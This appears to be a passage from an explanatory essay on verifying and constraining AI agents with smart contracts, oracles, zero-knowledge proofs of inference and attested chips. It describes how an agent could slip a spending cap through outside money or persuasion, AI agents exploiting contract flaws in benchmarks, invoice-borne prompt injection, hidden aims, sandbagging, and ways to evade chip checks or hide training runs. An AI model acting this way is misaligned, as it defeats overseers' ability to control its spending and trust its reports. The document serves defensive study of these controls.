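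A refused request also leaves evidence if the agent submits it, because the blockchain records failed transactions and charges for them. But the agent can first test each payment on a private copy of the blockchain and submit only those that succeed, which keeps refused requests out of the public record.

This contract lets the agent spend 1,000 dollars at 23:59 and another 1,000 at 00:01, which its author may not have intended. To prevent this, the contract would have to store the time of each payment and add up the payments from the last 24 hours, which costs more gas. The contract also counts tokens instead of dollars. The company would probably use a stablecoin, a token that its issuer promises to redeem for one dollar, but if the token lost its value, the cap would no longer equal 1,000 dollars.

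### Money and actions outside the contract

The contract controls only the money it holds and cannot restrict the agent's other actions. If the agent also has a company credit card number, it can spend 5,000 dollars on the card while the contract's total stays at 870. It can also agree by email to buy from a supplier on credit, read forbidden files, or persuade an employee to pay from another account.

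Blockchains make one of these escapes easier because they let users open accounts without registration or identification, which Allen and colleagues list among the features that make cryptocurrencies relevant to AI. An agent can generate a key pair in a fraction of a second and ask a customer to pay into an account the company doesn't know about. The cap therefore depends on ordinary controls that keep the agent away from other money.

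Unless the company adds privacy tools, anyone can also see the amount of each payment the agent makes on the blockchain and the account that receives it. A competitor who learns which account belongs to which supplier can then follow the company's purchases.

### Identity and payment standards

Several standards for payments by AI agents appeared in 2025. Under x402, introduced by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, a web server answers a request with a price, and the agent returns a signed payment authorisation. The authorisation usually specifies the recipient, the exact amount and when it is valid. Google's Agent Payments Protocol adds signed "mandates" that record what the user allowed the agent to buy, and also covers payment cards. Visa and Mastercard have their own schemes for identifying agents to shops.

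An account that is itself a contract can enforce a daily total, which signed authorisations for single payments don't do. Under ERC-4337, an Ethereum standard in use since 2023, a contract can serve as an account, so every payment has to pass through its code. The company could put the cap in that code and let the agent use ordinary payment services.

ERC-8004 is a proposed Ethereum standard for agent identity whose contracts went live in early 2026. It sets up public registries that give each agent a number, collect feedback from its customers and record checks of its work. The number identifies whoever controls the entry, not the model that runs the agent, so an operator could replace a reliable model with an unreliable one under the same number. An operator could also register a thousand agents and have them give one another positive feedback.

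OpenAI expects stablecoin payments by agents to grow, so it included code from Tempo, a blockchain built for such payments, in the security test it announced in *Introducing EVMbench* (2026). Allen and colleagues think blockchain payments may suit agents because fees are low and the systems don't assume a human owner. But they say supporters have mostly shown that such payments are possible and still need to show that they are better than conventional ones. The lack of a human owner is also a drawback for oversight because it leaves nobody to hold responsible.

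### Approvals, delays, deposits and escrow

The contract could let the agent pay up to 200 dollars alone and require signatures from several managers for anything larger. Suppose a thief has a 1 percent chance of stealing any one manager's key in a year. If a payment needs three signatures out of five and the thefts are independent, the chance that the thief gets enough keys that year is about 1 in 100,000. But if the managers all use the same software, one flaw could expose every key. Threshold signing, which Allen and colleagues describe, offers similar protection without a contract. Several parties each hold part of a key, and enough of them can sign together without ever assembling it.

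A contract can count signatures, but it can't check whether the managers understood what they signed. Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost $1.4 billion in February 2025 after staff approved a transaction that their screens showed incorrectly. Fortune's *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto* (2025) put this theft at roughly 40 percent of the year's total.

A smart contract can delay an agent's payments so that people have time to notice a problem. For example, the agent announces a payment of 800 dollars, and the contract sends it 24 hours later unless the auditor cancels it. The contract can guarantee the delay, but the delay only helps if somebody is watching. Delays also take away the speed that automated payments are meant to provide. In October 2026, thieves took more than $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance in about twenty minutes, according to Forbes' *Hakeri tokom ove godine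 ukrali 8,7 milijardi dolara u kriptovalutama* (2026). A day's delay on large withdrawals would have given Binance a chance to stop them, but exchanges keep money in internet-connected wallets so that customers can withdraw it quickly.

A contract can use a deposit to punish breaches that it can't prevent. The company could lock up 20,000 dollars, which it loses if anyone proves a specified breach. This works well when the proof consists of signed data. If the company shows two auditors different versions of its log for the same day, either auditor can submit both signed roots. The contract checks the signatures, confirms that the roots differ and takes the deposit. It should destroy part of the money instead of paying it all to whoever reports the breach, because the company could otherwise report itself through a friend and get everything back.

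The deposit must be large enough to deter cheating. If a breach gains the company 5,000 dollars and the chance of detection is 20 percent, the deposit must exceed 25,000 dollars. Even then, it deters the company that put up the money, and the agent may have no reason to care. A deposit also differs from a fee, which honest participants lose too. For example, according to *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (Ng, 2026), the developers of Firedancer, software for running the Solana blockchain, require researchers to destroy one SOL, Solana's currency, for each bug report they want considered for a reward.

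Escrow helps protect the buyer and the supplier from each other's bad faith. The agent pays 400 dollars into a contract, which releases the money to the supplier when a warehouse clerk signs for the paper and refunds it if nobody signs by a deadline. This assures the supplier that the money exists and the company that the supplier can't take it early. The contract can't confirm that the paper arrived, so a dishonest clerk can cheat the supplier by refusing to sign.

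Escrow is stronger for digital goods. A seller can encrypt a dataset, publish the hash of the decryption key, and let the contract pay whoever reveals a key with that hash. The seller then reveals the key and collects the money in the same transaction. The buyer still needs evidence, such as a zero-knowledge proof, that the key decrypts the right data.

### "Did the agent behave safely?"

Suppose a contract holds 50,000 dollars of the company's money and returns it after 30 days if the agent has behaved safely. A smart contract can read only what is on its blockchain, so an outside service, called an oracle, has to report whether the agent has behaved safely. Allen and colleagues stress that an oracle can show that data came from a particular source, but not that the source is right. People may also disagree about what "safely" means.

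One proposal is to have a jury judge the agent. Kleros, a blockchain arbitration service, draws jurors at random from people who have locked up its tokens. Jurors who vote with the majority earn money, and the others lose some of their tokens. If 40 percent of the pool is corrupt, a jury of three reaches the corrupt verdict about 35 percent of the time, and a jury of fifteen about 21 percent. If 60 percent is corrupt, the jury of three reaches it about 65 percent of the time, and the jury of fifteen about 79 percent. These figures assume that the honest jurors know the truth. In practice, they would judge the agent from logs that the company supplied, and they would be paid for predicting the majority, which may not require studying the logs carefully.

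Staked reporters are quicker. A reporter posts the answer "safe" with a deposit, and the answer stands unless somebody challenges it within a few hours by posting their own deposit. One honest, well-informed challenger is enough to correct a false report, provided that whoever settles the dispute is also honest. UMA, which runs such a system, settles disputes by a vote of its token holders. In March 2025 they wrongly settled a bet worth about $7 million on the prediction market Polymarket, as though Ukraine had already agreed a minerals deal with the United States. One holder reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes. Anyone who read the news could see that error, but if an agent quietly copies a confidential file, there may be nobody able to challenge the report.

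Many oracles combine answers from a committee. Allen and colleagues note that this protects the data's origin if fewer than some fraction of members, such as a third, are malicious. When the committee reports a price, the contract can use the median, so two dishonest members out of seven can't push the result outside the range that honest members reported. Combining answers doesn't help much with safety, because members who read the same incomplete log will make the same mistake.

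Attested feeds are meant to remove the reporter's discretion. Website data is hard to prove to outsiders because the site and the visitor share the key that protects the connection, so the visitor could forge a page. Town Crier fetches the page inside a secure chip that signs the result. DECO splits the connection's key between the visitor and the oracle, so neither can forge the page alone. A feed like this could extend the company's cap to money outside the blockchain. If the bank's website shows that the agent's card spent 1,200 dollars on 4 March, a contract could take the company's deposit, but only after the money had been spent.

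No website records whether an agent behaved safely. An attested feed could relay an auditor's verdict, but the auditor could instead sign the verdict and send it directly to the contract. A zero-knowledge proof could show that a particular program examined the log and returned "safe", but not that the program was right or the log complete.

The company would do better to replace most of the question with rules that a contract can check, such as a spending limit, a list of recipients and a deadline for publishing each day's log root. A named auditor can decide the rest. The contract also needs a default in case she doesn't reply, but either default gives someone a reason to stop her from replying. The company benefits if the default returns its deposit, and whoever receives the money benefits if the deposit is forfeited.

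### Promises to an AI system

Some researchers want contracts that bind humans for the benefit of an AI system. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers AI systems that have unintended aims but are too weak to have a good chance of taking control. Developers might offer such a system something it wants in return for help against more dangerous successors. But the system can't be sure that the developers will keep their promise. If it thinks there is a one-in-four chance that they will, they have to promise about four times as much for the same effect.

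*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) develops a scheme suggested by Gabriel Weil, a law professor. In the deals Nardo describes, AI systems promise to be safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028, and humans promise to compensate them later if checks show that they kept their side. Schemes for such deals differ mainly in whether the AI system has to rely on courts, on a trust set up for its benefit, or on particular people keeping their word.

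A smart contract could reduce this reliance. The developer could lock a million dollars in a contract that pays a trustee in 2029 if the AI system has complied, and leave itself no way to withdraw the money sooner, even if it changed its mind. But the contract would still need someone to decide whether the system had complied, which is the oracle problem again. Paying the system directly would also be difficult, because a developer that controls the system's computers could read the system's secret key.

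The AI system may not be able to check that the contract exists. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* concedes that it may be hard to make promises credible because humans have so much control over what an AI system knows. The developer could show the system a simulated blockchain containing a million dollars and a convincing set of validators. Access to several independent nodes would make this deception harder, but would also connect a possibly hostile system to the outside world.

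*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* is more hopeful about credible promises, but less sure that a worthwhile deal exists. It gives less than an 80 percent chance that a large and clearly recognisable range of terms would suit both sides, and says people underrate the risk that the AI system will fail to deliver. A published honesty policy, which Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* proposes for AI companies, is a simpler way to build trust. A policy can cover many kinds of statement, whereas a contract covers only the payment written into it. However, the company can break a policy, and the AI system would have to judge from the company's record whether it will.

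### Thefts and contract flaws

The best-known contract failure happened at The DAO, an investment fund that ran as an Ethereum contract and raised about $150 million in 2016. That June an attacker took 3.6 million ether, then worth about $50 million. The contract sent money before reducing the recipient's balance, so the attacker could withdraw the same balance repeatedly. The cap contract above avoids this by updating its total before sending. The DAO's rules then kept the attacker from moving the money for about four weeks. In July most of Ethereum's users adopted new software that transferred it to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. A minority refused and kept using the original ledger, which became Ethereum Classic.

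Losses are now much larger, although estimates differ. The analysis company Chainalysis counted $3.4 billion stolen in 2025, according to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise*. Frances (2026), in *Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026*, cites $2.72 billion for 2025 from the tracker DefiLlama and $8.74 billion for the first ten months of 2026. Binance accounts for $6.36 billion of the 2026 figure. Excluding Binance, losses were about 5 percent lower than in the same months of 2025, although the number of incidents rose from 120 to 325.

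Thieves took most of this money without exploiting flaws in contracts. Binance's own systems signed the withdrawals after an attacker got in through an engineer's laptop, according to The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026). Forbes cites figures from TRM Labs, which traces stolen cryptocurrency, on 100 thefts that it attributes to North Korea since 2022. Only 13 involved flaws in code, and they made up about 1 percent of the value stolen. Other thieves rely more on such flaws. A rounding error in Balancer, a trading application, cost its users more than $120 million in November 2025.

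Researchers have also measured how well AI agents find and exploit these flaws, always on simulated blockchains. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, built the SCONE-bench test from contracts that thieves had attacked. OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm drew most of their test, EVMbench, from open competitions in which reviewers search a contract's code for flaws.

| Test | Material | Result |
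|---|---|---|
| SCONE-bench, full set | 405 contracts attacked between 2020 and 2025 | Ten models together exploited 207, for a simulated $550.1 million |
| SCONE-bench, attacks after the models' training data ends | 34 contracts | Three models together exploited 19, for up to $4.6 million |
| Xiao and colleagues' search for new flaws, October 2025 | 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws | Two models each found the same number, two, worth $3,694 |
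| EVMbench, February 2026 | 120 flaws from 40 reviews | Best scores: 45.6 percent found, 41.5 percent fixed, 72.2 percent of a selected subset exploited |
| Peng and colleagues, March 2026 | 22 real thefts after the models' release | Up to 65 percent found; no success in 110 attempts to exploit them |

The search for new flaws barely paid for itself. Running GPT-5 on all 2,849 contracts cost $3,476, which left a profit of about $109 per flaw. But the cost was only $1.22 per contract, and Xiao and colleagues expect it to fall. On EVMbench, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0 percent at exploiting flaws, against 33.3 percent for GPT-5 about six months earlier. (OpenAI's announcement counts 117 flaws, not 120.)

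Peng and colleagues' result of zero shows how much the test conditions matter. Their agents had to collect the blockchain's data and the necessary tokens without hints, while Xiao and colleagues gave theirs plenty of starting money and counted a success if any of eight attempts worked. Peng and colleagues also finished their experiments on 8 March 2026, so their result is weak evidence about later models. EVMbench may overstate the models' abilities, because most of its flaws were public before the models were released. The security company OpenZeppelin (2026) found that it marked at least four flaws as highly severe that nobody could exploit in practice. Ng reports that HackenProof, a service that pays for bug reports, received about 6,100 a month in the third quarter of 2026, 2.4 times as many as in the previous December. Many of the additional reports are invalid or duplicates.

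A contract as short as the spending cap has little code in which a flaw could go unnoticed. The company can also limit its losses by keeping only two or three days' money in the contract. Xiao and colleagues found that the value of an attack depended mainly on how much money the contract held and hardly at all on how complex its code was.

### Code that somebody can repair

If nobody can change the cap contract, the company can't raise its own limit after a bad quarter, and neither can a thief who steals the managers' passwords. But nobody can fix a mistake in the contract either. Allen and colleagues also warn that combining AI agents with decentralised systems could produce agents or contracts that nobody can stop. An agent that controlled its own permanent contract would be a problem for its overseers.

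Many developers therefore split a contract in two. The first contract is permanent, holds the money and passes each request to the second, which contains the rules. An administrator can fix mistakes by pointing the first contract to new rules, but could also install a rule that sends all the money to one account. The guarantee then depends on trusting whoever holds the administrator's key, much as it would with a bank.

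The company could require three of five signatures, including the auditor's, for any change, and a week's delay before the change takes effect. It could also give a guard a key that can only stop payments. This key needs to work immediately, because a flaw could keep costing money during the week's delay. Mike Blank of the blockchain company R3 told Ng that the real difference will be between systems where a stolen key can drain everything and those where it can only pause operations.

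The token may also have an administrator. The National reports that more than $2.3 billion of the money stolen in the Binance theft was frozen in stablecoins. An issuer could use the same power, perhaps on a government's orders, to block the agent's payments or a reward promised to an AI system, regardless of the contract's code.

Formal verification is used to find mistakes before release, when they are still easy to fix. A program checks a mathematical proof that a property holds for every possible sequence of requests. For the cap, the property might be that "spent" never exceeds 1,000. This holds at the start, when "spent" is 0. A new day resets "spent" to 0, and the only line that increases it runs after a check that the new total is at most 1,000. So if the property holds before a request, it also holds afterwards.

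This proof is correct, but the property it establishes is too weak. If the contract had a second function that sent money without changing "spent", the property would still hold while the agent emptied the account. A better property is that no more than 1,000 dollars leaves the contract on any calendar day, but that still permits the two payments of 1,000 dollars on either side of midnight. An attempt to prove that no more than 1,000 dollars leaves in any 24 hours would fail for this code and reveal the problem.

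The proof also assumes that the compiler, the blockchain and the token behave as described. It covers only the code that the developers checked, so it may no longer apply if an administrator replaces the rules. To prevent this, the permanent part could reject any new rules that lack a machine-checked proof of the 24-hour limit. The AI researchers Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro extend this idea to physical devices under the name "provable contracts". The administrator could then repair or improve the other rules but could never raise or remove the limit, even if the company later had a good reason to raise it.

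## How can an outsider check which computation was run?

The computers that maintain a blockchain can check a payment by redoing the arithmetic, but they can't repeat the work of a language model. Suppose the auditor has tested a model and approved it for the supply-ordering agent. The company rents that model from a provider, which runs it in its own data centre and sends back text. The provider could save money by switching to a smaller model, and the text wouldn't reliably reveal the switch. A regulator has a similar problem with training. If a developer declares that a training run stayed below a legal threshold, the regulator sees only the finished model and the developer's figure.

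There are two main ways to check such claims: zero-knowledge proofs of the computation, and signed reports from attested hardware.

### Turning a model into equations

The provider first publishes a short fingerprint of the model's weights, called a commitment, which prevents it from changing the weights later. It must then prove that these weights turn the prompt into the reply.

Ordinary inference (running a trained model) is awkward to prove because it uses rounded decimals, and the order of the additions affects the rounding. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 gives 1,000 if the 1,000 comes first, because each 4 is rounded away, but 1,010 if the two 4s are added first. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a system for proving a model's replies, therefore replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and fixes every rounding step. It proves replies from this version exactly.

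The provider runs the whole-number model and keeps every intermediate value. Each value must satisfy an equation. For example, if a neuron has weights 3 and −2 and receives the inputs 5 and 4, its output must be 3 × 5 − 2 × 4 = 7. Some functions are hard to write as sums and products, so the provider looks up their values in a fixed table and proves that every input-output pair it used is in the table.

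Because the arithmetic is modulo a prime, a prover could cheat by swapping numbers that are equal under that modulus. Modulo 17, for example, a prover could replace a 20 with a 3 and still satisfy the equation. Sable uses a prime of about 2.1 billion and proves limits on the values so that neither side of an equation can wrap around. For example, the sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers is at most about 540 million, which is below the prime.

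The verifier doesn't check these equations one by one. Most of them are long sums, and a method called sumcheck reduces the work of checking a sum of 2ⁿ terms to *n* short rounds. For example, suppose the prover claims that four committed numbers, 2, 5, 1 and 4, add up to 12. These numbers are the values of *f*(*x*, *y*) = 2 − *x* + 3*y* when *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1.

1. The prover adds up the two values of *y* and sends the result, *g*(*x*) = 7 − 2*x*. The verifier checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 7 + 5 = 12, then picks a random number, say *x* = 3, and computes *g*(3) = 1.
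2. The prover sends *h*(*y*) = *f*(3, *y*) = 3*y* − 1. The verifier checks that *h*(0) + *h*(1) = −1 + 2 = 1, picks *y* = 4 and computes *h*(4) = 11.
3. The prover opens its commitment to show that *f*(3, 4) really is 11.

If the true total is 12 and the prover claims 13, it has to send a false line in step 1. Two different lines cross at most once, so the false line almost certainly gives the wrong value at a random *x*. The prover then has to keep making false claims until step 3 exposes the error. Sable draws these random numbers from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities. For matrix products, the lines become curves that can cross a few times, which barely raises the chance that a false total passes. In practice, the prover derives the random numbers by hashing what it has already sent, so it can produce the whole proof without waiting for the verifier.

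A valid proof shows that the committed weights, run in the specified way on this prompt, produce this reply. It doesn't show that the weights belong to the model named on the invoice. Lim and Yong (2026) point out in *Seal, Then Sample* that a commitment binds particular weights, not a marketing name, so the auditor has to compute or confirm the commitment when she tests the model. She also needs the complete prompt, because hidden instructions from the company could change the reply.

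Hiding a model's weights requires an additional layer of random masking, which Sable doesn't have. Solberg estimates that closed weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so Sable in its current form suits models whose weights are already public.

### The cost of a proof

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives two reasons why proving takes much longer than running the model. AI chips are built for low-precision arithmetic, while proofs need exact arithmetic on larger numbers. The prover also has to commit to every intermediate value, and these can take up far more memory than the model. For 16,384 tokens on a 32-billion-parameter model, Sable commits to about 600 billion numbers.

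Even so, costs have fallen quickly. Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that hides the weights, on 2 November 2026.

| System | Model | Proving speed | Proof size | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | Under 200 kB | Not given |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | 41 to 50 times |
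| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | About 110 tokens a second | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | 72 to 94 times |
| Attestable (company's own figures) | Gemma 4 31B | 53 tokens a second | 4.4 to 7.9 MiB | Not given |

The figures for zkLLM and Attestable come from Xia and colleagues, and those for FlashProve from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The slowdowns aren't directly comparable because Solberg measured Sable against his own software for running the whole-number model, while Anthropic measured FlashProve against vLLM, a widely used and heavily optimised program. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system called VerInf needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same Llama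 model. FlashProve would take about nine seconds. Attestable has not published its code, so outsiders can't confirm its results.

Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. If the supply-ordering agent makes 200 such requests a day, the proofs cost 12.80 dollars and take up about 28 GB. The auditor needs about an hour on one processor core to check them. The cost is affordable for an agent that spends up to 1,000 dollars a day, but a provider that handles ten million such requests a day would pay 640,000 dollars a day for proofs.

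The need for a whole-number model may be a bigger obstacle than the cost. On a standard text, Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token as the original at only 86.3 percent of positions, though its versions of two newer Qwen models score within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic. For FlashProve, Solberg cites disagreement at 6.8 and 9.4 percent of positions on two sets of text. Even at 6.8 percent, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match throughout if the disagreements were independent. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched FlashProve's model at every position. A provider therefore can't run its usual model and prove the reply afterwards. It has to serve the whole-number version, and the auditor should test that version too.

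By default, FlashProve checks only one token per request, the most likely next token after a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but accepts some tokens that weren't the model's first choice. It handles at most 1,024 tokens and doesn't cover random sampling, which most chatbots use. Sable covers the whole reply, including sampling and the decision to stop. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a follow-up preprint, extends the proof to tool calls and hidden prompts, and reports 8-MiB proofs for models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters.

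Anthropic proved the security of FlashProve's protocol in Lean, but Help Net Security notes that the paper, the Lean version and the running code might not match. Infobae adds that the time it takes to produce a proof could leak information about the weights.

### Checking a sample

The auditor can reduce the computation needed by demanding proofs for only a few requests, chosen at random after the provider has answered. This works well against a provider that routinely cheats to save money. If it used a cheaper model for 10 percent of 10,000 requests, 50 proofs would expose it with a probability of about 99.5 percent. Sampling gives little protection against a single serious act, however. If someone tampered with one reply, such as the one that sent a payment to a thief, 50 proofs would find it only 0.5 percent of the time.

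Lim and Yong apply the same idea inside a single request. The provider splits the model into chunks and commits to the values that pass between them. The verifier chooses which chunks the provider must prove. On a small model with 47 chunks, proving seven of them took 22 percent of the time needed for all 47. The provider must always prove the first and last chunks, so only five of the seven came from the other 45, and a single bad chunk among those 45 had an 11 percent chance of being selected. In a test on a 70-billion-parameter model, with three random chunks out of 161, a bad chunk had a 1.9 percent chance. At that rate, catching a repeated fault with 95 percent probability would take 160 independent audits.

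The provider must not control the random choice of which chunks to check. If it derives the choice by hashing its own commitments, it can keep changing a commitment slightly until the choice misses the bad chunk. Lim and Yong measured 12.5 milliseconds per attempt on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The auditor can prevent these retries by recording one set of commitments before supplying a fresh random number.

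Other methods do without a full proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to all the intermediate values and reveals only those along one path through the network. Checking them took about 12 milliseconds, and the data came to about 3.4 MB. In the same tests, zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. But the verifier sees only the values on the revealed path, so it may miss an error elsewhere.

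An auditor who has the model's weights can check a computation by rerunning the request. *TOPLOC* makes this practical for ordinary floating-point arithmetic by storing a compact fingerprint of the intermediate values that tolerates small rounding differences. In its developers' tests, it detected every changed model, prompt and precision setting and raised no false alarms. Those tests don't rule out the possibility that a provider could study the fingerprint and design a cheaper model to match it.

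### From a fused key to a signed report

Attestation is much faster because the chip runs the model normally and only has to sign a report about its software. The process has four steps.

1. The chip maker fuses a secret key into each chip at the factory and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts, it checks the maker's signature on its firmware. In a measured boot, each piece of software also hashes the next piece before starting it, and the chip stores the hashes.
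3. The auditor sends a random number. The chip signs a report that contains the hashes and that number, which stops anyone from replaying an old report.
4. A verifier checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the hashes with a list of approved software.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, as having keys fused in at manufacture and a secure boot that accepts only signed firmware. Software in a protected area of the server's main processor verifies the H100's report, so the auditor also has to trust that processor and its maker.

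The auditor wants to know which weights were used, but the report identifies only the software. The approved software therefore has to either hash the weights as it loads them and include the hash in the report, or refuse to load any weights except the expected ones. A mistake in that software would make the report misleading even if every signature were valid.

Attestation can enforce which software is run if someone withholds a necessary key until the report passes. For example, a developer could give a data centre encrypted weights and release the decryption key only to machines running the approved software. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents confidential inference as a set of tools for protecting the company's model weights and its users' data.

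Large models usually run on several chips at once. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) said that confidential computing on AI chips did not yet support this, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Ansari repeated the claim in April 2026, relying on that report, so newer chips may already have removed the limit. Like other long-lived devices, these chips need post-quantum keys from the start.

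### When the audited company owns the chip

Cloud companies adopted confidential computing to reassure customers who share machines with strangers. In an audit, however, the party under suspicion may have the machine in its own building and could tamper with it physically. Ansari quotes a RAND report finding that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Designers of confidential computing generally treat sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope.

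Researchers have broken protected environments without sophisticated equipment. Ansari cites attacks on Intel's SGX, including Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SGAxe. Some infer secrets from side effects such as timing, and others cause processor errors that the attacker can exploit. An attacker with physical access to the hardware has more options. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) reports that the most common physical attack on secure boot disturbs the chip's voltage while it checks a signature. An unprotected chip may then run firmware that its maker never approved.

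Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers. Companies trying to avoid fees or reporting duties would mostly look for flaws in firmware and licence checks. Well-funded groups could measure a chip's power use or glitch its voltage with equipment that anyone can buy. States could cut chips open and edit their circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would be implausibly expensive, so the greater danger is a back door added during design or manufacture. Ansari concludes that the hardware only needs to leave evidence of tampering, much as nuclear inspectors rely on seals.

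That argument is stronger for meters than for signing keys. To hide a large training run, a company would have to tamper with the meters on thousands of chips. But with the signing key from just one chip, it could sign reports for software that the chip never ran. The verifier can limit the damage by rejecting reports that claim more work than one chip could do, and by cancelling a key once it appears in two places. Keeping the machines in a building that the audited company doesn't control would help more.

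### A guarantee processor beside the AI chip

Petrie and colleagues propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), hardware designed for this harder case. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a small second computer, the guarantee processor, which would monitor everything that enters and leaves the chip. The processor could sign statements about the chip's work and encrypt the chip's data. Its design would be open source so that rival states could inspect it for back doors.

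If somebody tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger a mechanism that erases the secret keys and, optionally, blows tiny fuses to disable the AI chip permanently. Petrie and Aarne think visible evidence of tampering is enough for reports on past work. A promise about future work needs the self-destruct mechanism, because otherwise the owner could remove the guarantee processor and carry on.

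The guarantee processor could also enforce rules. It might prevent use outside an approved region, stop a training run at a fixed amount of computation, require an unexpired licence for large jobs, or let a model move only to other protected chips with its safeguards in place. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the owner, a regulator or a group of states could hold the power to change the rules. Chips could be set to stop working unless they install an update every three months. As with an upgradeable smart contract, much of the guarantee then depends on who can approve an update.

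The proposal expresses confidence that some version is feasible, but says early versions may have to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be. It describes stopping developers from training a model to underperform on a capability test as a very difficult open problem. The chip could prove that the test took place and what the score was, but the score might be a poor measure of what the model can do. The proposal also says that a complete list of dangerous capabilities probably can't be written in advance.

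Time is another difficulty, because Petrie and Aarne want FlexHEG ready for large data centres by 2027. They estimate that adding it to new chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would stay useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Even if a manufacturer had started when they published in April 2025, protected chips would not have replaced older ones until between late 2028 and early 2033. They therefore also consider attaching the guarantee processor to existing chips, for example by replacing the network card. This is faster, but an attacker may find the processor easier to disconnect.

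### Was the training run as small as declared?

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A common estimate is six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is under the threshold. Ansari notes that the EU, like the US and the UK, has relied on developers' own figures and has no independent technical means of checking them.

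Nobody can yet prove a full training run of this size. Xia and colleagues report that one system, VeriLoRA, takes two to four minutes to prove a single step of fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on to an existing model. Proving the step takes about 1,000 times as long as running it. At that ratio, a 90-day training run would take almost 250 years to prove on the same machines.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids this by proving only that a finished model achieves a stated result on inputs the auditor chooses. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the proof took 131 seconds and the check less than half a second, although part of the proving time is an estimate based on smaller measurements. The proof does not show how much computation the training used.

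A developer can instead save the model's weights at regular intervals, along with a record of the data used. An inspector then reruns the training for a few intervals and checks that each rerun leads to the next saved version. Ansari describes a proposal by Yonadav Shavit in which the chips would record hashes of the weights, and the two sides would rerun samples of the training on a cluster that both trust. If the training were divided into 500 equal intervals, rerunning ten would take 2 percent of the original computation.

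Rerunning samples can confirm that the declared run took place, but it can't reveal an undeclared one, just as a company's own log can't reveal missing entries. To rule out a secret run, the inspector has to account for the chips' time. Suppose a developer owns 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run of 10²⁵ operations would occupy all of them for about 29 days. If trustworthy records cover all but ten days of the year, the developer can't have hidden a run that large on those chips, though it could have rented others. Ansari cites a calculation that training BLOOM, a 2022 model, could have been split into 58 pieces small enough to escape notice. A developer can also stay under the threshold by training a small model on the answers of a large one that it never releases.

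Ansari rates 20 hardware-related mechanisms by how close they are to use. Cloud billing records, coarse monitoring of electricity use and physical inspections are available now. Commercial attestation and software that estimates a chip's location from signal delays could follow soon. Trustworthy metering on the chip, proofs of training, FlexHEG and attestation that can withstand a hostile state all need more research. Ansari calls it speculative to require several parties' keys before a training run can start. The H100 already counts operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and firmware can access them. The ratings predate Sable and FlashProve, but those systems prove inference, so they give little reason to raise the rating for proofs of training.

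### Comparing the methods

| Method | Main assumption | Cost | Readiness | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof of a reply | Sound hashes or other hard problems, and correct verifier code | Roughly 40 to 95 times ordinary inference | Research prototypes | Whoever links the commitment to the approved model |
| Sampled proofs | The same, plus a random choice the provider can't influence | A fraction of a full proof | Research prototypes | The same, plus whoever supplies the random number |
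| Rerunning with fingerprints | Cheaper models don't produce matching fingerprints | One more run per checked request | Working software | The person who reruns the request, who needs the weights |
| Attested chips | Nobody has extracted a key or changed the hardware | Close to ordinary inference | On sale; not built for a hostile owner | Chip makers, and whoever guards the machine |
| FlexHEG | The enclosure detects tampering | Its designers aim for 1 to 2 percent of data-centre cost | Design stage | The supply chain, and whoever approves updates |

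An auditor could combine the methods by requiring attestation for every request the supply-ordering agent makes and a zero-knowledge proof for a random few, or for any order above 500 dollars. The provider would have to defeat both the chip and the proof system to cheat on a large order. This works only if the provider uses the whole-number model for every request, because it could not later prove a reply from the ordinary model.

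None of these methods shows that the approved model is safe. If a supplier hides an instruction in an invoice and the model responds by ordering $900 of unneeded paper, the proof is still valid, because the approved model did produce that order. The proof is also valid if the model has a hidden aim that the auditor's tests missed. A proof can make those tests more useful by showing that the model in service is the one she tested, but she still has to decide whether the tests were good enough.

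## Has anyone designed a complete system, and does the argument hold?

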